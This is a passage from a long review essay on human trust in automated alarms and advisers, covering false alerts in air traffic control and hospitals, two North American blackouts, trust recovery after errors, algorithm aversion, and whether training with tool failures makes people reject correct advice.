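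Spillover probably happens only under some conditions, including a very high rate of alarms. A grid operator who stops trusting the absence of an alarm will spend time studying lines that are fine, and other work will suffer, while one who stops trusting warnings may let a line overload.

### Alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic control has the best field evidence, because computers record both the alerts and the paths of the aircraft. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. US controllers must "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay and take appropriate action".

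Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. They judged whether each alert was true, whether and how soon an aircraft changed course afterwards, and whether the aircraft came too close. They found that 47 per cent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or late responses to true ones, which suggests that controllers had not learned to disregard alerts. Aircraft at those facilities did not come too close more often either. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

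This is good news, but it contradicts the laboratory results less than it seems to. Just over half of the alerts were true, and in the experiment by Getty and colleagues people became slow only when the share of true alarms fell somewhere below 39 per cent. Manzey's students mostly checked alarms in this range when they could. The comparison also covers only five facilities, and a busy facility may differ from a quiet one in staffing and traffic as well as in false alerts.

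Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) wrote *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* for the Federal Aviation Administration. Officials had requested the work after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The researchers matched 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said at 5 centres that handle aircraft en route and 17 facilities nearer to airports. Controllers gave no response to 62 per cent of the en-route alerts and 44 per cent of the others.

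None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the agency's term for letting aircraft get too close, although the lack of response looks like a cry-wolf effect. When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67 per cent of the time. About a third of the alerts were so short that the controller must already have dealt with the problem, or it had gone away by itself. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts were unnecessary or a nuisance, meaning the alerts were correct by the software's own rules but gave the controller no useful information.

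That figure is much higher than the 47 per cent in the other study, mainly because it measures something different. An alert about a real conflict that the controller has already solved is true but of no use to the controller. The two studies aren't fully independent. Both cover five en-route facilities from the same decade, and Allendoerfer and colleagues thank Wickens for comments on their analysis, so some of the same alerts may appear in both.

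The most extreme case comes from West Africa. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li had three experienced controllers review all 315 short-term conflict alerts that one system produced between January and November 2023. The controllers judged 313 of them (99.4 per cent) false. In 229 cases, the system had received two slightly different positions for one aircraft and issued an alert as if two aircraft were about to collide. In another 29, no real aircraft was in conflict, and in the other 55, the two aircraft were far enough apart.

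Seven of the 26 controllers who answered a survey said they inhibited these alerts because there were so many. The other 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and 19 of the 26 said false alerts increased their workload. The records contain no incident linked to a false or missed alert.

Nearly three quarters of the controllers still checked the alerts after a 99 per cent false-alarm record, which is remarkable if accurate. But people tend to describe themselves as conscientious in surveys, and the study did not record what the controllers did. The absence of incidents is also weak evidence about the cry-wolf effect, because only two alerts in eleven months were true, and ignoring the alerts could have led to an incident only in those two cases. The controllers also had a separate tool that predicted conflicts earlier and worked well, so the last-minute alert was seldom their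 first warning.

### Monitor alarms in hospitals

Hospital monitors sound very often, and *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of alarms in adult intensive care add nothing to nurses' work. Hospital researchers use the term "alarm fatigue" when staff stop responding, or respond slowly, because there are so many alarms.

For *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) collected 396,011 monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. In the two larger ones, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity ones within 132 seconds. Both times increased as alarms became more frequent. The typical response to a high-severity alarm was one second longer for every 128 additional alarms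 an hour, while the typical response to a low-severity alarm was one second longer for about every five.

So staff seem to put severe alarms first and let minor ones wait, which is sensible if the monitor ranks them correctly. However, the figures cover all alarms and don't show how many were false. A nurse with 128 more alarms an hour probably also has sicker patients and less time, and would be slower even if every alarm were true. The times also measure only how long staff took to acknowledge an alarm, not whether anyone then helped the patient.

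### Why the field and the laboratory differ

The most important difference is probably that controllers can see the traffic for themselves. They watch aircraft converge on the radar display for minutes before the software raises an alert, and often solve the problem first. An alert about something they have already noticed adds little, and ignoring it does no harm. Students ignored the most alarms in Manzey's first experiment, where they had only the red light to go on. Controllers are closer to the students who could check, except that controllers have usually checked before the alert arrives.

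Controllers also work under a rule that they must evaluate every alert, and can expect an investigation if they don't. Manzey and colleagues recommend such rules for high-risk work where nobody can check the alarm. They point out that pilots already have to follow the cockpit system that warns of mid-air collisions, however often it is wrong. The students had no such rule and lost only two points for a miss.

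The pace differs too. The West African controllers together received about one conflict alert a day, whereas the students judged a container every ten seconds. A false alert once a day is an irritation, but handling forty in a quarter of an hour takes so much work that ignoring them frees a lot of time.

Laboratory and field results may differ partly because of what researchers can measure. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows which alarms are true and supplies plenty of them. In the field, true alerts are few, so researchers may find no ignored ones simply because there were hardly any to ignore. This problem is smallest for Wickens and colleagues, who had roughly 260 true alerts, and largest for Diack and colleagues, who had two.

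Grid operators, like air traffic controllers, work under rules and watch the system all day. But an overload half an hour away is harder to foresee than two aircraft on crossing paths, because it depends on forecasts and on how power will redistribute across many lines. The less operators can anticipate or check a warning, the more their situation resembles that of the students in the first experiment, and the less reassuring the air traffic studies are.

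### What happened in two blackouts

Two large North American blackouts show why anyone searching accident investigations for grid operators who ignored a good tool first needs to ask whether the tool was working.

On 14 August 2003 a blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had failed that afternoon, and the joint US and Canadian investigation found that the operators did not know. Several of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and switched off without an alarm, and the operators were slow to act on telephone calls from other control rooms reporting trouble. If the operators made an error about the software, it was to rely too much on the absence of alarms.

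The blackout of 8 September 2011, in Arizona, southern California and part of Mexico, comes closer. Investigators from NERC and the federal energy regulator found that a program at the Imperial Irrigation District, a Californian utility, had calculated earlier that afternoon that losing one transformer would overload another. The calculation was right, but nobody acted on it because the operator wasn't watching the program's display and its alarms made no sound. The problem was how the control room had set up the program, so the case isn't evidence that earlier false warnings had taught the operator to dismiss it.

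Neither blackout, then, is a documented case of the cry-wolf effect on the grid. Blackout reports are also a poor place to look for such cases, because an operator can ignore a true warning without causing a blackout, and then nobody investigates. Comparing the warnings that operators dismissed on ordinary days with what later happened on those lines would be more informative, if utilities kept both records.

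## How much does one memorable failure weigh, and does trust come back?

One wrong answer can sharply reduce people's trust in a tool. In the clearest experiment, trust needed about twenty correct answers to recover. The published results show those people checking good advice a little more thoroughly afterwards, but don't show them rejecting it. Trust usually comes back if people keep using the tool, so the failures that do lasting harm are probably the ones that make people stop using it.

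### One wrong diagnosis

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested how a single failure affects people new to a tool. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch described the same experiment more fully in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). Eighty-eight engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a valve stuck or a sensor broke, a red light came on and an automated aid displayed a diagnosis. If the student confirmed it, the aid made the repair. Students could first check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, each of which appeared for ten seconds after a mouse click.

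The students had spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and only those who passed a test went on to the experiment. The researchers then told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then saw a run of correct diagnoses, five in some groups and twenty in others, followed by a final wrong one.

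The researchers tracked trust on a ten-point scale in the two groups that saw twenty correct diagnoses. Among students with no early failure, trust rose for an hour and a half, then fell to slightly below its starting level when the aid made a mistake. Among those whose session began with a wrong diagnosis, trust dropped at once and was still low after five correct ones. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never caught up with the other group's. A second failure at the end lowered it again, though by less than the first had.

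Students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4 per cent of the data they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0 per cent for those who had not. They did not take significantly longer, and they kept checking almost all of the data as their trust recovered.

The early failure also seems to have made students less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. When the aid went wrong at the end, 9 of the 44 students with no earlier failure accepted its diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one. Nearly all of that difference came from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses in between. Six of those with no earlier failure accepted the final diagnosis, and none of the others did. After twenty correct diagnoses, the counts were three and two. Each group had only 22 students, and Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of the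 number of correct diagnoses, so these counts can't show whether the protection wears off.

The experiment is much less informative about disuse. The researchers had told every student to check every diagnosis, so those who checked more were following the instructions better. Neither publication reports how many correct diagnoses students rejected, so we can't tell whether the early failure made anyone turn down sound advice. Checking also took little effort, so the students may have been like the trainee who underrates the overload tool but still rightly checks every warning. Their trust fell a lot, but perhaps not enough to make ignoring the aid seem sensible.

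### Is twenty to one an overreaction?

Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that failures affect trust more strongly than successes do. Needing twenty successes to make up for one failure may not be as harsh as it sounds, because a person who simply counted successes and failures might need as many.

If someone judges a tool by the share p of its answers that have been right so far, then after another wrong answer it takes p/(1 − p) right answers to bring the share back to p. That is 19 right answers for a tool that has been right 95 per cent of the time, and 1 for a tool that has been right half the time. The better the tool, the more right answers it takes to make up for a mistake, and the students had heard that this one was very good.

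A longer record doesn't change how many successes it takes to recover from a failure, but it does reduce how far the share of correct answers falls. If the tool has been right 19 times out of 20, another failure lowers the share from 95 to about 90 per cent. If it has been right 190 times out of 200, the share falls only to 94.5. A steep drop in trust is therefore reasonable in a beginner and much harder to defend in someone who has seen a long record. The students who saw their first failure after twenty correct diagnoses had watched the aid get 20 out of 21 right, yet they trusted it slightly less than before the session began. That looks more like an overreaction than the slow recovery does, although the comparison is rough because a trust rating is not an estimate of probability.

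Only 66 per cent of the overload tool's warnings are true, so about two true warnings should make up for one false one. An operator who knows this rate should hardly react to a single false warning. One who has heard that the tool is excellent, and takes that to mean its warnings are nearly always true, will be shocked by the first false one. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, cite evidence that people who expect the most from automation lose the most trust when it fails.

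### Which failures weigh most

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson argued in 2006 that an automated aid loses trust when it fails at something its users find easy. Software often fails for reasons unrelated to how hard a task is for a person, but people seem to judge it as they would a colleague. An engineer who can't add is unlikely to be good at power-flow studies, so it is natural to think the same of a tool that makes a silly mistake. For example, if nobody has entered an outage into the overload tool, its warning about the dead line looks ridiculous, but operators can learn very little from it about how accurate the tool's forecasts are on an ordinary day.

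Later evidence is mixed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, cite two studies in which people thought a system less accurate when it failed on "easy" tasks than when it failed on hard ones. In their own experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

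People bid less after seeing more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a clear difference. They suggest that people may not mind a tool with unhuman weaknesses as long as they can see where the weaknesses lie, and both patterns were easy to spot in this experiment. In an exploratory analysis, they also found signs that errors on easy tasks matter more to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

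A chance to win 50 cents with a tool that works nine times in ten is worth 45 cents, and with one that works half the time it is worth 25. The tool's value therefore fell by 20 cents between the best and worst records, but bids fell by only 6. People who had seen one error bid far too little, while those who had seen five bid close to what the tool was worth. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some may have doubted their own skill, and cautious people bid low anyway. Even so, the bids seem to reflect a general wariness that the errors increased only slightly.

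People can also lose trust over one fault while missing a more harmful one. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee had engineering students run a simulated milk pasteuriser with a faulty pump. Trust fell when the pump's display gave erratic readings. It did not fall significantly when the pump itself ran at the wrong rate, although that was the fault that lowered the students' scores. Most participants never noticed anything wrong with the pump. After further work in a driving simulator, Lee concluded that a failure's consequences affect trust more than the fact that it happened. That fits the trainee who blacked out a simulated city, whose false warning differed from others in its consequences.

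An error probably also damages trust more if the tool expressed high confidence. In a 2023 experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues had people bet on an AI system's answers. They found that a few answers with misleading confidence were enough to reduce trust, which then recovered very slowly.

### Early errors and late ones

Researchers disagree about whether an error does more harm at the start or later on, partly because they measure the harm in different ways.

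In his dissertation, *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had younger and older adults drive a simulated farm vehicle for an hour with a system that warned of deer ahead. The system's 11 errors in 240 events all came in the first half for some drivers, all in the second half for others, and throughout the hour for the rest. Drivers who had encountered errors more recently gave the system lower ratings at the end, and an error-free half hour seemed to repair much of the damage. But drivers who encountered errors throughout the hour checked the road for themselves most often. Their system was no less accurate than the others', but it never went long without a mistake.

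Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) asked 208 people to judge 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an algorithm. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors. A student experiment at a conference of the Berlin University Alliance found that people trusted an AI adviser more if its error came early, but followed its advice about equally either way. The students who ran it wondered whether many participants had noticed the errors.

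Other evidence also suggests that trust is most vulnerable at the start. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports an experiment with 234 people that tested an exercise meant to teach participants when to follow an AI system's advice. They examined the system's performance critically, as if debugging it. Afterward they followed its advice less, and the researchers suspect this was because participants had seen its weaknesses too early.

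These findings can be partly reconciled. A late error is fresh in people's minds when the researcher asks how much they trust the tool, so it lowers their rating more. An early error comes when they have little else to judge the tool by, so it can change how they use it from then on. Which of these matters more may depend on how much choice people have. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports that the timing of errors no longer significantly affected people's use of an algorithm once they had more control over how to use its predictions. Operators have a good deal of control over what they do with an advisory, so timing may affect them less than it affects people in experiments who must either accept or reject the advice.

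### Algorithm aversion

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's tendency to abandon an algorithm for a human forecaster after seeing the algorithm make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. Most of the students described earlier behaved similarly, choosing their own answers over those of a far more accurate detector.

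If operators share this habit, they will judge the overload tool more harshly than they judge the neighbouring control room, whose staff also sometimes phone in mistaken warnings. This would be disuse if the tool is more accurate. But an operator can ask a colleague what caused a mistake, and may have good reason to think the colleague won't repeat it. Software that gives no reasons may repeat its error, so some of the extra harshness could be fair.

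Later studies have made the pattern look much less general. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which people favoured algorithms over human judgement, and well-known cases in which people accept automated advice too readily. The results depend on whether a task seems objective or a matter of taste, whether people can override the algorithm, and whether the researcher describes the algorithm as a novice or an expert.

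People can also see a system err repeatedly and still accept most of its good advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. The teams failed to use correct advice in only 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have helped. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had been right at first. The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that underuse was the bigger problem.

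The exception came when one of the AI systems agreed with a team's wrong answer. Teams then had support for what they already thought, and they rejected the correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time. An operator who doubts an overload warning and then sees no problem on a second screen is in a similar position, and may dismiss the warning even if he or she has never seen the tool fail.

### How distrust keeps itself going

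A person who stops using a tool also stops collecting evidence about it. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) uses a computer model of human memory to study how trust develops. The simulated person searches aerial images for a target and can ask one of two helpers where to look: an automated helper that answers at once but is right only 70 per cent of the time, or a human commander who is always right but takes five seconds.

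The model stores each attempt as a memory of the situation, the helper chosen and the result. Memories fade with time, so recent and frequent experiences count for more. Before each choice, the model combines memories of similar situations into an expected search time for each helper and picks the helper with the shorter time. Lebiere and colleagues built the model from the choices of 16 real people.

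Extra failures then lowered the automated helper's accuracy to about 63 per cent. In one version of the task, the simulated person had originally chosen the commander 28 per cent of the time. This rose to 40 per cent when the extra failures were spread evenly over the session, and to 49 per cent when the same number were packed into the first third. Packing them into the middle third had about the same effect as spreading them out, so the additional rise came from failing early, before the helper had built up a good record, and not from failing several times in a row.

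Lebiere and colleagues mention that a biased choice can become self-fulfilling because it affects which experiences come next. Each time the simulated person in their model picks the commander, it stores another memory of the commander and none of the automated helper, so good experiences with the helper take longer to offset its early failures. These are predictions from a model, and the researchers leave it to later experiments to confirm them with people. It is also unclear how far the model's estimate of the helper's reliability fell along with its use of the helper. The article's text describes a significant drop, but its table of estimates shows none.

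Operators can also come to trust a tool too little without misjudging anything they see. If 100 new operators each give up on the overload tool when its first two warnings are false, roughly 12 of them will give up, since about 34 per cent of its warnings are false. Those operators stop reading its messages and learn nothing more about it. Operators whose first two warnings were true may wrongly think the tool is perfect, but they keep using it and soon meet a false warning. Because only the overly trusting operators have their first impression corrected, the group as a whole ends up trusting the tool too little.

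When good operators act on a warning, they also lose the chance to see whether it was true. If the tool predicts an overload and the operator shifts generation to prevent it, no overload occurs, even if the warning was false.

| What the operator does | After a true warning | After a false warning |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it | No overload | No overload |
| Ignores it | Overload, unless someone else acts | No overload |
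| Checks it first | The check predicts an overload | The check predicts none |

In the seven months of the earlier example, an operator who followed all 288 warnings would have seen 288 half-hours without an overload and no sign of which warnings had mattered. The only overloads that operator saw would have been the 10 that the tool missed. A very good tool could therefore look almost useless to the person who follows it most faithfully. An operator who ignored every warning would get better evidence of the tool's accuracy, because most of the predicted overloads would happen, but this would not be an acceptable way to learn.

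Checking avoids this difficulty because operators see the evidence before they act. In the Berlin experiment, students could compare every diagnosis with the raw data, which may be one reason their trust recovered at all. Without a check, someone has to work out afterwards what would have happened if the operator had done nothing.

### When trust comes back

Most evidence of recovery comes from people who kept working with the tool. Lee and Moray (1992) studied trust in a simulated control task. Later researchers cite their work as evidence that one failure can reduce trust considerably and that trust recovers when the automation runs well for long enough afterwards. Sanchez considers his own results consistent with this.

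Trust can recover even if the fault remains. Jieun Lee describes an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which trust fell when a pump had a constant error, but returned once the participants worked out how the error behaved. An erratic error, which they couldn't work out, kept lowering their trust. Similarly, an operator who discovers that the overload tool always predicts 5 per cent too much current can subtract 5 per cent and keep using it.

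The best example from real work comes from the railways, where Balfe and colleagues observed experienced signallers at four British signalling centres working alongside software that sets routes for trains. Parts of the network had used such software for decades. It doesn't announce which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience. If they expect a poor decision, they can set the route themselves first or disable the software on one stretch of track. They seldom switch it off completely, and generally only during extreme disruption. When the researchers compared trust ratings with what signallers did, the strongest factor was how well they understood the software, whereas in laboratory studies it is usually the software's reliability.

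Balfe and colleagues class these interventions as disuse, but under the definition used here they are disuse only if the software's own choice would have been good enough. A signaller who overrules one decision still sees the software make many others that day, so they can get evidence that might restore trust even after a bad decision. But the study observed signallers at work for only 90 minutes, so it can't show whether any of them had lost trust and regained it.

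Pilots are a harder case, because a collision-avoidance system may seldom have to act. Balfe and colleagues cite a study of test pilots with a prototype of such a system, whose trust depended on its false-alarm rate, performance and transparency, and on how familiar they were with the manoeuvre. The study did not examine whether trust affected their use of the system. But unlike the overload tool, a system that pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground acts by itself, so even a sceptical pilot who leaves it on sees what it does and can often judge whether the ground was really close.

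Trust also recovers much faster in a laboratory than it would in most control rooms. The Berlin students saw twenty correct diagnoses in two hours because something on their spacecraft broke every few minutes. The overload tool gives about ten warnings a week, so its operators would need two weeks to see twenty, and about a third of those would be false. A tool that warns of a rare emergency once a month would take nearly two years to give twenty warnings, even if all of them were true.

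## Does practising with tool failures make people reject sound advice?

Practising with failures makes people check a tool more carefully. It is less clear whether it also makes them reject good advice, because the researchers who staged failures in training were worried about people trusting tools too much and seldom measured whether they trusted them too little. Recent studies of lessons about AI mistakes counted how often people turned down correct advice. In one, a few minutes' reading nearly doubled the share of correct advice that students rejected, while in another, a two-hour workshop barely changed it.

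Practising with tool failures can change how readily people accept advice, or how well they tell good advice from bad. If it only makes them harder to convince, they will reject more wrong advice but also more correct advice. A study that reports only how many of the tool's errors people caught therefore can't show whether they got better at judging its advice.

### Wrong diagnoses and missed faults

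The experiments most like control-room work used the same kind of simulated spacecraft as Reichenbach and colleagues did, with an automated aid that raises alarms and diagnoses faults.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested 24 participants on such a system and included wrong diagnoses in the training. They measured how much information participants looked at before accepting a diagnosis, and whether they followed false ones. Meeting these failures in training made participants check significantly more, though it did not remove the risk completely. A 2006 paper on the same kind of training compared students who had met false diagnoses with a group that had only been told the aid might fail. The students who had met false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but did not watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent.

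Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested the opposite failure, in which the aid misses faults. Twenty-four engineering students spent four hours learning to find faults by hand, and on another day learned to use the aid. The researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check. The aid then missed two of the ten training faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest. The students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how they had done, so nobody could overlook the misses.

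In the test that followed, 14 faults occurred in 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine correctly and then missed the tenth. Among the students who had only heard about failures, 80 per cent overlooked that fault until the system was in an extreme state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses. During the quiet periods before the first nine faults, the students who had experienced misses also called up more information, 19 items a minute compared with 14.

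When the aid missed another fault three faults later, the difference had gone, with 18 per cent of one group and 22 per cent of the other overlooking it. The second group had apparently learned from a single miss during the test what the first had learned in training. Each group had only about a dozen students (one was excluded), so each person accounts for at least eight percentage points.

None of this made students warier of the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60 per cent of the data they needed to verify a diagnosis. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, split almost equally between the groups. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the data that proved it wrong.

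Bahner and colleagues did not count how many of the 11 correct diagnoses in the test students rejected. But if training had made the students generally distrustful, they would hardly have accepted a false diagnosis as often as they did. On this evidence, two misses in ten did not make students distrust the diagnoses too much. Their extra monitoring wasn't excessive either, because the aid also missed faults in the test.

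### Does distrust stay with the function that failed?

In both Berlin experiments, students became warier of whatever had gone wrong and treated the rest of the aid as before. Lee and See recommend this specificity. An operator who has seen the overload tool miss overloads should watch heavily loaded lines more closely and still act on its warnings.

The evidence is mixed. Bahner and colleagues note that their result contrasts with Muir and Moray's 1996 finding that distrust spread from one function of a system to another. Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms made people rely less on an alarm's silence, but misses did not slow their response to its alarms. If this pattern holds generally, staged false warnings are more likely to reduce operators' reliance on the tool's silence than staged misses are to impair their response to true warnings.

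Learning to distrust one part of an aid also leaves people vulnerable to failures they have not practised. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process. The aid was fully reliable for some, gave wrong diagnoses for others, and missed faults for the rest. A week later, all of them worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned in training that the aid's alarms were unreliable but its diagnoses could be trusted. The week's delay makes the result more useful than most, since trainees rarely use what they learned immediately after training.

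The groups' different training also gave them different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test. This is somewhat reassuring, given the concern that training can make people too distrustful. However, an operator on the job would need far longer to collect the same evidence about the tool. We also can't tell from equal trust at the end how people treated good advice at the start of the session, when the training would have mattered most.

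### Caution in the wrong place

Practising with an instrument that never fails also has a drawback. In *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, Youmans and Ohlsson (2005) had 181 psychology students run a simulated juice factory. The students mixed liquid from two tanks and tried to produce as much juice as possible without overheating the mixture. Coloured tanks and needle gauges both showed the temperatures. Each student practised with only one of these displays, then worked with both on the screen. The researchers told them to switch displays if they had trouble with one.

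Halfway through each round, one of the displays began to show the supply tanks as cool whatever their real temperature. Students did about as well as those with two working displays if the faulty one was the display they had not practised with, but most overheated the factory if it was the one they knew. Among students trained on the colours, only 6 per cent completed the first round when the colours failed, against 60 per cent when the gauges failed. By the third round, after an average of more than 90 decisions, these figures had risen to 36 and 70 per cent. Students trained on the gauges recovered better when the gauges failed, improving from 23 to 50 per cent.

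A smaller experiment with 36 students suggested what people did instead of switching displays. The students took no longer to decide after the failure, so they were probably not stopping to work out what had gone wrong. Among the only nine students who practised with the colours and then lost them, the amount of liquid added fell by about one unit a round on a scale of zero to seven. This delayed the overheating, but they then needed more steps to reach the production target.

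The experiment can't show whether failure training causes disuse, because the failures came after practice and the displays gave readings rather than advice. But it does point to a kind of overcorrection that a log of rejected advisories would not record. After the overload tool has failed, an operator may keep accepting its warnings but run every line with a wider margin. The operator would then be turning down cheap power unnecessarily, though this would look prudent to an observer.

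### Lessons about AI mistakes

The debugging exercise by He and colleagues comes closest to practice with an AI adviser's failures. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI system that gave a verdict and highlighted the words behind it. The system was right on 80% of the reviews in the two main batches of ten. Between the batches, 177 of the 234 participants worked through eight practice reviews and learned after each whether the system had been right. It was wrong on four of them. The other 57 participants judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

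After the practice, participants followed correct advice less often. When they had been wrong and the system right, they switched to its answer 30 per cent of the time, down from 38. The drop was largest, from 43 to 29 per cent, in the group that practised on the system's worst cases first. Participants also got no better at resisting wrong advice, and kept their right answers 61 per cent of the time, down from 64. However, the changes did not differ significantly from those in the group without the exercise, so some or all of the decline may come from something else, such as tiredness. Before the exercise, participants had also rated the system as right about six times in ten, when it was right eight times in ten. A practice set in which it was wrong half the time was unlikely to correct that underestimate.

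Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, found the clearest loss. Thirty-six Estonian pupils in their last year of school solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers shown to them, half of which were wrong. Nineteen first read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

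The 19 pupils who had read about ChatGPT's limits rejected 28 of the 76 correct answers they saw, while the other pupils rejected 13 of 68. The pupils who had read about the limits accepted 37 of 76 wrong answers and the others accepted 38 of 68, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rejecting wrong answers didn't help the pupils much. They did so 69 times, and in 47 of those cases they then chose another wrong answer. Rejecting a correct answer always meant getting the puzzle wrong, because the researchers removed ChatGPT's suggestion from the options once a pupil had declined it. Real operators can usually change their minds, so the experiment makes distrust somewhat more harmful than it has to be.

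The lesson may have made pupils a little less willing to take any advice. Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains their result, because it should also have lowered the acceptance of wrong answers. But acceptance of wrong answers did fall, by 7 points, and with so few pupils the true fall could well have been as large as the 18-point fall for correct answers. The drop in accepting correct answers was also small, at less than one puzzle per pupil.

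Earlier studies they cite had better results. Morrill and Noetel (2023) reported that a five-minute text made people less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject correct advice. Bo and colleagues (2024) reported the same for explicit reminders to verify an AI system's output.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer lesson. At a French school, 76 pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how AI chatbots work and fail. They practised predicting whether a chatbot would answer a question well, checking the answer and revising the question. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot, and so did 40 pupils who had not attended. For each problem the researchers suggested a question to put to the chatbot. Half of these suggestions left out information the chatbot needed, and the pupils didn't know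 this.

Pupils who took the workshop accepted fewer poor suggestions than other pupils and about as many good ones. They judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and after accepting a poor suggestion they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others. They also scored modestly higher on the problems.

This is the best evidence that people can learn scepticism without rejecting sound advice, but it has limits. The advice was a suggested question rather than an answer. The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop instead of choosing pupils at random, and 27 pupils who had attended it missed the test. The workshop seemed to affect responses to poor suggestions more than responses to good ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

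| Study | Lesson | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Eight practice cases, half with wrong advice | 38% before, 30% after | 36% before, 39% after |
| Puppart and Aru | Text, read in about four minutes | 81% without, 63% with | 56% without, 49% with |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop | 79% without, 74% with | 67% without, 52% with |

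The hotel review figures are lower than the others because they cover only cases in which the participant had first disagreed with the system. In each row, the gap between the two right-hand columns shows how well people separated good advice from bad. That gap grew in the French school study and shrank in the other two.

One possible reason is that the French pupils had the problem on paper and could see when a question left out half of it. Nobody can check whether a stranger really stayed at a hotel, so participants who learned that the system was often wrong could do little except trust it less. Three studies that differ in almost every respect can't establish this explanation, but it is consistent with the Berlin results, in which students who had met false diagnoses had data to check and used it.

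Telling people to be sceptical, without any practice, seems to do no good. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online sorted images with the help of invented AI advice that got worse for part of the session. Some received neutral instructions, while others were told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. The sceptical instruction made performance worse but did not change how much people said they trusted or distrusted the advice, so a trainer who relied on those ratings would have missed its effect.

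### Is failure practice cheap insurance?

The Berlin experiment with missed faults gives the clearest case for staging failures. Both groups learned to watch for misses after experiencing one. The trained group experienced theirs in a practice session, while most of the other group first let a fault run to an extreme state. In a real plant or control room, that first fault might cause serious harm, so an hour or two on a simulator is worth spending to avoid it.

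Practising with tool failures does more harm if trainees also come away rejecting good advice. People already reject a lot of it without any training. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser was right 75 per cent of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5 per cent of trials. For every 100 pieces of advice, they rejected about 21 correct ones and about 10 wrong ones, so they would have done better to follow all of it. Extra information about the advice raised the share of good decisions from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent, but only because people followed the adviser more often; they got no better at spotting its mistakes.

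For the overload tool, the earlier figures (190 true and 98 false warnings, a gain of 100 units for acting on a true one and a loss of 10 for acting on a false one) give an estimate of how many true warnings operators could ignore before training did more harm than good. Suppose an operator would otherwise follow every warning, and training teaches them to recognise all 98 false ones. That saves 980 units. Ignoring ten true warnings, or one in 19, would cancel the whole gain. No real course will teach anyone to recognise every false warning, so in practice it would take fewer.

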